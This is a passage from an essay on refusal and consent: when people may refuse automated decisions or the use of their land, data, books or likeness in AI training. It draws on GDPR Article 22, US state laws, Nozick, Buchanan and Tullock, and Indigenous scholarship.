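The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. These can include automatic rejections of loan or job applications. Companies may still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

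The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company could have an employee approve every output without reading it. Regulators say human involvement must be meaningful. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed the gap further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make automated decisions easier for companies, and Britain had already loosened its own version that year.

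Article 22 covers decisions but not care. If software refused someone insurance cover for therapy, the article would help her, but it would not entitle her to a human therapist.

American law has no general federal right to a human decision. In 2022 the Biden White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that called for human alternatives, but it was not binding. States have gone further:

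- California requires businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, to let people opt out from January 2027. There are exceptions, and a business can usually offer an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision instead.
- Since 2025 California has also required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision that denies insurance cover because a treatment is not medically necessary.
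- Colorado's legislature passed a right to appeal to a human reviewer in 2024, and postponed it in 2025.

In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered unlawful or too burdensome, so some of these rights may not last.

The cost of a human alternative depends mostly on how many people ask for it. If an agency makes N decisions, a share s of people choose a human, and a human decision costs h while a machine decision costs a, the extra cost is

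N × s × (h − a).

Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, and each costs $50 if a human makes it and $1 if a machine does. If 2% of people ask for a human, the extra cost is $980,000, or 98 cents per decision. If 30% ask, it is $14.7 million, or $14.70 per decision. The agency could lower the share of people who ask by hiding the option behind a long telephone menu, and this would look like a success if judged by cost alone. It could also charge people who ask for a human the extra $49. That may be acceptable when someone wants to speak to a person about a phone bill, but for a benefits claim it would mean that only people with money could refuse the machine.

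The formula omits the cost of keeping human workers skilled. If only 2% of patients want a human to read their scans, the hospital's radiologists will read few scans and lose their skill, and the human alternative will get worse each year. To prevent this, the hospital would need its radiologists to check many other scans too. Susienka similarly warns that reliance on AI discourages institutions from training people for these roles.

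Choice can also create unfairness. If defendants could pick a human or a machine, they would pick whichever was more lenient, and two people who committed the same crime would receive different sentences if one had a better-informed lawyer. A court could avoid this by giving everyone a human judge, who might consult a machine. Everyone would then bear the drawbacks of a human decision, including defendants who did not want one.

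In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that a general right to a human decision is worth having. He argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better, since human decisions are often biased and opaque too. His argument is persuasive for parking fines and tax refunds, where people mainly want the right answer. It does not answer Susienka's point that a defendant loses something even when the machine is right. A government could reasonably guarantee a human for the decisions she describes, at public expense and without asking people for their reasons, and let people challenge errors in other decisions.

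## When a refusal should be a veto: the cases compared

A defendant who insists on a human judge doesn't stop other people from letting a machine handle their parking fines, but an owner who refuses to sell a parcel in the middle of a planned park can stop the park for a whole town. Both may be equally sincere, so strength of feeling alone cannot justify a veto. The table compares the seven cases on five questions.

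| Case | Is it the refuser's own? | Can the use go on without it? | Can the use be undone? | Who may speak? | What do others lose if the refusal stands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste at Wellenberg | The land is the village's, the risk partly the canton's | No, unless there is another site | Only at great cost | Village voters, and arguably the canton's | A place for waste that already exists |
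| Black Hills | Yes, by treaty | No | Partly, by returning federal land | The tribes, through their members | Some public land |
| Havasupai blood | Yes | Yes, except for studies of the tribe itself | The blood can go back, the papers cannot | Each donor, and the council for findings about the tribe | A few studies |
| Māori speech | The recordings are, the language is not | Yes | Rarely, after training | The speaker, and the tribes for the archive | Better software for learners |
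| Books in AI training | Yes | Yes, unless most authors refuse | Rarely, after training | The author | Almost nothing per book |
| Digital replicas | Yes | Yes | Rarely, once people have watched | The person, then close relatives | Little, if satire and history stay free |
| Jobs kept human | Only her own treatment | Yes | Mostly, if human workers keep their skills | Each client for herself | Nothing, or the machine itself if the law bans it |

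Someone who objects to what other people do with what is theirs has to persuade them and should not have a veto. This applies to a person who wants nobody to use an AI therapist, and to a te reo speaker who wants to stop others from selling recordings of their own voices.

When people refuse the use of something of their own, it usually matters most whether that use can go on without it. A novelist and a Swiss villager may object with equal force, but a developer can train a model without the novel, while burying waste at Wellenberg requires the site itself. If one book makes no difference to a model, a developer could argue that using it does the author no harm, but leaving it out does the developer no harm either. The books matter to the developer only collectively, which is a reason to worry about thousands of refusals but not a reason to override one.

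The Black Hills do not fit this pattern. Returning them would mean the United States giving them up, and other people would lose something too. Yet the Sioux have one of the strongest claims in the table, because the government had promised them in writing to take no land without the signatures of three-quarters of their men. Whoever makes such a promise accepts in advance that a refusal may cause losses, and cannot later use those losses as a reason to ignore it.

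Whether a use can be undone affects when a developer should ask permission. Refusals are usually easier to reverse than uses. For example, it is hard to remove a book from a model that has already been trained on it. So when nobody knows what a person wants, waiting is the smaller mistake, unless somebody else is in urgent need.

### Why payment does not license the use

The best-known argument against taking first and paying later is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her and asks why others should not cross it whenever they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave her no worse off in her own view.

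One of Nozick's answers concerns who gets the gain. Suppose a developer would pay up to $5,000 to use a book and its author would accept $1,000. If they bargain, they will agree on a price in between. If the developer may use the book without asking and pay full compensation afterward, it pays $1,000 and keeps the whole $4,000 gain. A court could order the price they would have agreed on, but Nozick points out that the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

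The author in this example has a price, but someone who has none cannot be fully compensated. Nozick notes that a rule permitting every compensated crossing would in effect forbid a crossing that nobody could compensate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* makes the point in Calabresi and Melamed's terms, explaining that when due compensation is impossible, a claim protected only by a liability rule becomes equivalent to one protected by a property rule. A liability rule that required full compensation would therefore give a categorical refuser a veto. She loses it because courts set an "objective" price instead.

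Nozick also argues from fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger told that same person, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will pay you $2,000," he would spend the month jumping at noises. He would be much less anxious about a stranger who might borrow his car on the same terms. A system that allowed paid assaults would frighten everybody, including people who were never attacked and so never paid.

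People can fear humiliation in the same way, as Nozick mentions in passing, and this fits digital replicas well. If anyone could publish a fake sexual video of anyone else for a fixed fee, most people would have reason to worry, however generous the fee. The argument fits books badly because few authors worry much about a company scanning their novels. Authors have to argue instead that a system of paid crossings uses people as means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, payment can make up for a loss of welfare without removing the wrong of the use.

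Nozick thought that paying people afterwards may be enough when asking for their consent first is impossible or very costly, for instance because they are in a monastery under a vow of silence. But he did not extend this to people who have refused. Research review boards observe a similar limit when they waive consent, and it applies just as well to AI training. Even when a developer cannot trace someone, a small saving in negotiating costs would not justify going ahead on Nozick's view.

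The argument has two weaknesses. First, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Nozick treats rights as claims to compensation in one chapter and as powers to decide in a later one, and the two are hard to combine. If rights only protect people from ending up worse off, they don't rule out a use that leaves someone better off. OpenAI could then say that te reo speakers gained from a speech recogniser trained on their voices without permission. Nozick's argument needs rights to be powers to decide, but he asserts this more than he defends it. Second, he never properly explains why rights should outweigh other people's welfare in every case except, perhaps, when catastrophe threatens. His argument is therefore most convincing where little is lost by honouring a refusal.

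### Saying no as an exercise of authority

Nozick's refuser is an individual protecting what is hers. Some Indigenous scholars describe a different kind of refusal, in which the person or people refusing have the authority to decide, and the person asking may lack that authority.

The anthropologist Audra Simpson, a Mohawk from Kahnawà:ke near Montreal, develops this idea in *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014). Many people there refuse Canadian and American citizenship, and some travel on passports issued by the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy to which the Mohawk belong. In 2010 British officials would not accept these passports from the confederacy's lacrosse team, and the players missed the world championship in England rather than travel on American or Canadian ones. Simpson argues that people who ask a state to recognise them concede its authority to do so, while people who refuse its passports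 do not. As a researcher, Simpson also refused to publish things that members of the community did not want outsiders to know.

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang applied the idea to universities in *R-Words: Refusing Research* (2014). They argue that researchers tend to invite marginalised people to speak only about their pain, that some knowledge is not for universities to have, and that a community may need something other than research. On this view, a tribal council that turns down a study is deciding whether research should happen there at all, and need not show that the study would be risky.

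Under this theory, the reasons for a refusal don't have to be sincere. We don't ask whether France sincerely cares about its border before respecting it. A judge who asked whether the Sioux truly regard the Hills as sacred would already have assumed that they need a good enough reason to keep them, but the treaty made their reasons irrelevant. The theory also explains why a higher offer can be insulting, since such an offer treats a government's decision as a customer's hesitation.

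But authority covers only certain people and things. The Havasupai council has authority over its territory and members, while a novelist has authority only over her own work. The theory also supports a dissenting member's refusal less than a council's. Even if this kind of refusal becomes a legal veto, the parliament that grants it can take it away, as the voters of Nidwalden found and First Nations in British Columbia may soon find.

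Researchers who adopt refusal as a principle still have to decide who can refuse. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal among the values of its method and urges technologists to respect communities' self-determination over data. It analyses 140 web pages about missing and murdered Indigenous people in North America, which the researchers plan to release as an open dataset to preserve stories that academic work tends to leave out. Many families would probably be glad of the attention. A family that did not want a daughter's death included would need a way to refuse before the release, because the researchers could not recall the copies.

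### What a veto costs other people

Suppose a project needs the agreement of every one of n people, and each refuses with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is

(1 − p)^n.

| People who must all agree | Chance if 1 in 100 refuses | Chance if 1 in 1,000 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

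If an all-or-nothing project needs the consent of 500 people and each has a 1% chance of refusing, it almost never happens. If the use is separable, the project loses only 1% of its material, whether it involves 500 people or 500 million. These figures assume that nobody bluffs. Giving each person a veto over a large all-or-nothing project therefore comes close to banning it.

People do not decide independently. If the 500 people belong to 50 families of ten that decide together, and each family has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone agrees rises from 0.7% to about 61%. Hold-outs lower that chance, because they add to the number who refuse.

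The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which decision rule a person would choose for her group before knowing what the group would decide. She expects that if a rule requires more people to agree, others will impose harmful decisions on her less often, but reaching agreement will take more time and bargaining.

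*The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, concludes that she would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort, because only unanimity protects her completely. *The Costs of Decision-Making* explains that dictatorship takes the least time and effort but leaves her exposed to whatever the dictator decides. She will usually choose a rule in between.

The book does this with curves, but made-up numbers show the idea. Suppose k members of a group of 100 must agree to a decision, and each member expects 100 − k dollars of harm from others' decisions. Her share of the bargaining costs is 900 / (101 − k) dollars, which rises steeply as k nears 100 because the last few people gain the power to hold out.

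| Rule | Expected harm | Bargaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | $99 | $9 | $108 |
| 71 must agree | $29 | $30 | $59 |
| All 100 must agree | $0 | $900 | $900 |

With these figures, 71 is the best rule. Unanimity costs her more than dictatorship, although it never harms her.

Buchanan and Tullock's analysis is a strong argument against individual vetoes over shared projects, but it supports them over separable uses. When each author decides only about her own book, the authors don't need a common decision, so nobody can hold one up. The only remaining burden is asking each author. If someone would lose something beyond price by being outvoted, the harm she expects no longer falls smoothly as the required majority rises, and she would want near-unanimity however difficult the bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock themselves expected people to demand larger majorities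 for decisions about basic rights.

A supermajority is the usual compromise. If each of 100 people has a 20% chance of refusing, they have practically no chance of unanimity, but about a 91% chance of reaching the three-quarters that the Fort Laramie treaty required. But up to a quarter of them may then lose something they would never have sold.

Vetoes also favour the status quo. Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that a universal right of consent is impossible as well as impractical. In the Swiss case, for example, if the people near a proposed site can veto it, the waste stays where it is, near other people who may not have agreed to that either. Giving both groups a veto leaves no permissible outcome. The same problem arises when someone refuses to allow the return of land or the deletion of an archive. A veto over change is therefore easiest to defend when doing nothing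 leaves nobody with a serious grievance.

Some people who lose out because of a refusal never find out. A patient does not know about the treatment that researchers failed to discover because donors withheld their samples, so she cannot object at a hearing. This is probably the most serious harm that vetoes cause in medicine, and officials should count it. But a person's need does not always give her a claim on what somebody else has.

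A Pennsylvania judge faced an extreme form of this problem in McFall v. Shimp (1978). Robert McFall, who had a fatal bone marrow disease, asked the court to order his cousin David Shimp, the only known suitable donor, to give him marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not compel him, and McFall soon died. Few people would want the police to hold Shimp down. The ruling shows that a person can keep a veto over their own body even when the use is not separable and another person will die without it. Data and land do not necessarily deserve the same protection, since taking them does not involve entering anyone's body.

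### Telling a refuser from a bargainer

The motives for a refusal matter only when that refusal can block a whole project, and the obvious way to learn them is to keep raising the offer.

That is a poor test. An owner who turns down $1 million has shown only that her price, if she has one, is higher than $1 million, and no series of offers can prove that she has none. The test also measures how much people need the money, and the offer itself can change their answer, as it did near Wellenberg. If a company raises its offer to anyone who says "never", people will also learn to say it to get more money.

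Courts have long judged sincerity without using money as a test. During the Vietnam War, American law exempted men from combat if religious training and belief made them opposed to all war, and defined such belief by reference to a Supreme Being. Daniel Seeger would not say whether he believed in one, though his draft board accepted that he was sincere. In United States v. Seeger (1965), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. It asked whether his belief held a place in his life like that of belief in God in a religious person's life. Officials could judge whether a man "truly held" a belief, but not whether the belief was true.

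Draft boards looked at what a man had said and done before he had anything to gain, and at letters from people who knew him. The equivalent for an author would be a record of turning down similar offers, as Tom Waits had with commercials. Such a test favours people who are articulate or well connected and is unfair to anyone whose conviction is new. It also requires people to disclose beliefs that research ethics allows them to keep private.

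The draft also usually required a man who refused all military service to do two years of civilian work instead, such as in a hospital. This discouraged false claims without putting a price on the belief, because the objector still bore a burden roughly like other people's.

A similar device could work for land or data. A buyer could publish one price for everybody and promise that anyone who refuses may join later, but only at that price. Suppose the town offers every owner in Guidacres $9,000 for a parcel worth $8,000 to most of them. An owner who falsely claims her land is sacred gives up a $1,000 gain and cannot get more by waiting, while an owner whose parents are buried there gives up nothing she wants. The scheme would have to let the price rise for everyone at once, or it would stop people from bargaining together. And if every owner had to agree, a single sincere owner could still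 block the park.

Employment law has come to focus less on the motive for a refusal and more on the burden it places on the employer. Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian who delivered mail in Pennsylvania, would not work on Sundays. Federal law requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless doing so causes undue hardship, which many lower courts had for decades taken to mean anything more than a trivial cost. In Groff v. DeJoy (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer must show a substantial burden in the context of its own business. The employer cannot count co-workers' dislike of the religion as a hardship.

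This is a better model for AI than a test of sincerity. It would compare the cost to a developer of leaving a person out with the size of its business. A company that trains a model on hundreds of thousands of books could hardly call the loss of one book a substantial burden. The test would protect people who refuse for nonreligious reasons just as well, if lawmakers extended it to them. Its one flaw is that a small company could override a refusal that a large one must respect. The law should not let costs decide whether a company may use somebody's face or body.

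### Refusing to weigh consequences

A person can be sincere and still unreasonable. In 2026 Oldemburgo de Mello followed up the study of moral opposition to AI with two essays. *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* appeared in June. In the August essay, Oldemburgo de Mello asked whether a rule against AI is reasonable, and judged this by what people know about AI and about how moral attitudes form.

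Her evidence supports some doubt. In an earlier version of the study, one general attitude toward AI explained people's answers about art, companions and legal tools better than separate concerns about each use did. People whose views of AI paintings predict their views of AI legal advice may be fitting their reasons to a feeling. But they may also have one good reason that covers every case, such as a belief that the companies took their training data wrongly.

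Joseph Raz's work also supports the view that people sometimes should not weigh consequences. He calls some reasons exclusionary, meaning that they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Someone who has made a promise does not reconsider it each time a better option appears, because then the other person could not rely on it. Te Hiku Media is in this position because it made a promise to the people who recorded their voices.

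This defence covers the refusal to make exceptions, but it does not excuse a person from ever examining the rule. She should be able to say what the rule is for and which facts it depends on. If she opposes AI because she thinks it uses too much water, evidence about its water use should matter to her. But evidence about image quality is irrelevant if she opposes replicas of dead people because the dead cannot consent.

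An author owes other people an explanation for her refusal only if she wants a law that binds them, not if she just wants her own book left out. She can keep her novels out of every model and still sit on the committee that drafts the rules. Critics who stay away leave the drafting to companies that can afford lobbyists, though staying away may be reasonable when a consultation cannot change anything.

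### What each answer asks of developers and lawmakers

A person who refuses should have a veto over what is her own when the use can go on without it. Developers should leave the material out, record the refusal, and check that record before training each new model or passing the data to anyone else. Lawmakers should make one refusal enough, through a register that developers have to consult, and should require advance consent for faces, voices, medical records and recordings from small peoples. A scheme that lets developers pay a set fee instead of honoring a refusal would remove the veto.

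The best objection to requiring everyone's consent is that many people may never answer. If 1% of writers refuse and 60% say nothing, the developer loses 61% of the material, and most of that loss protects nobody's actual wishes. The rule would also favor companies that can afford to pay for permission. The objection is a strong reason to prefer a working opt-out for ordinary published text, but a much weaker one for a person's face, where a mistake is harder to repair.

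If the use cannot go on without the refuser's part, an individual veto would usually let one person decide for everyone. The developer then has a duty to look for a design or site that avoids the problem, as the builder of a data centre usually can. When no alternative exists, the lawmaker should let the affected people decide by a vote, with the required majority set before anyone knows what the project is, and leave any override to an independent court. People who are outvoted should receive redress and an admission that it does not make them whole. The objection is that governments always find their projects necessary, as the United States did when it wanted the Black Hills. The procedure must therefore exclude earlier promises and bodily integrity, so that a majority cannot vote to break a treaty or take someone's kidney.

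When a people refuses the use of material that names or describes it, the developer should find out who speaks for that people and seek its consent as well as the individual's. Lawmakers should recognise existing governing bodies rather than create convenient ones. Because this can give officeholders more power over their own members, members should stay free to join studies that leave out the people's name.

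People who refuse a machine for themselves can reasonably ask for a person instead when the decision could change their lives. People who object to what others use should get a say in making the rules, and a vote, but no veto. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a right for everyone whom AI affects to help govern it, through local councils and public audits. They warn that participation can become merely symbolic if nobody has to act on what people say. Their proposal also disadvantages categorical refusers, because if communities own data collectively, as the paper recommends, a majority can decide to use data that one member would have withheld.

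Some scholars want the law to go beyond both vetoes and participation. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, treat personal data as an extension of the person and propose banning some kinds of data extraction and high-stakes automated decisions even when people consent. This inalienability rule would suit cases in which people click "I agree" because they have no real choice. But it would also bind people who have refused nothing, such as a willing singer or a patient who prefers a machine.

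A suggestion of Nozick's would soften such bans. In his example, the law keeps a driver with epilepsy off the road to protect others, though the driver may never have hurt anyone. Nozick suggests that the people made safer may owe the driver something, such as the cost of taxis. By the same reasoning, a state that bans AI therapy should pay for human therapists for those who relied on the AI. This would make bans more expensive, but if a ban is worth having, the people who wanted it should be willing to share its cost.
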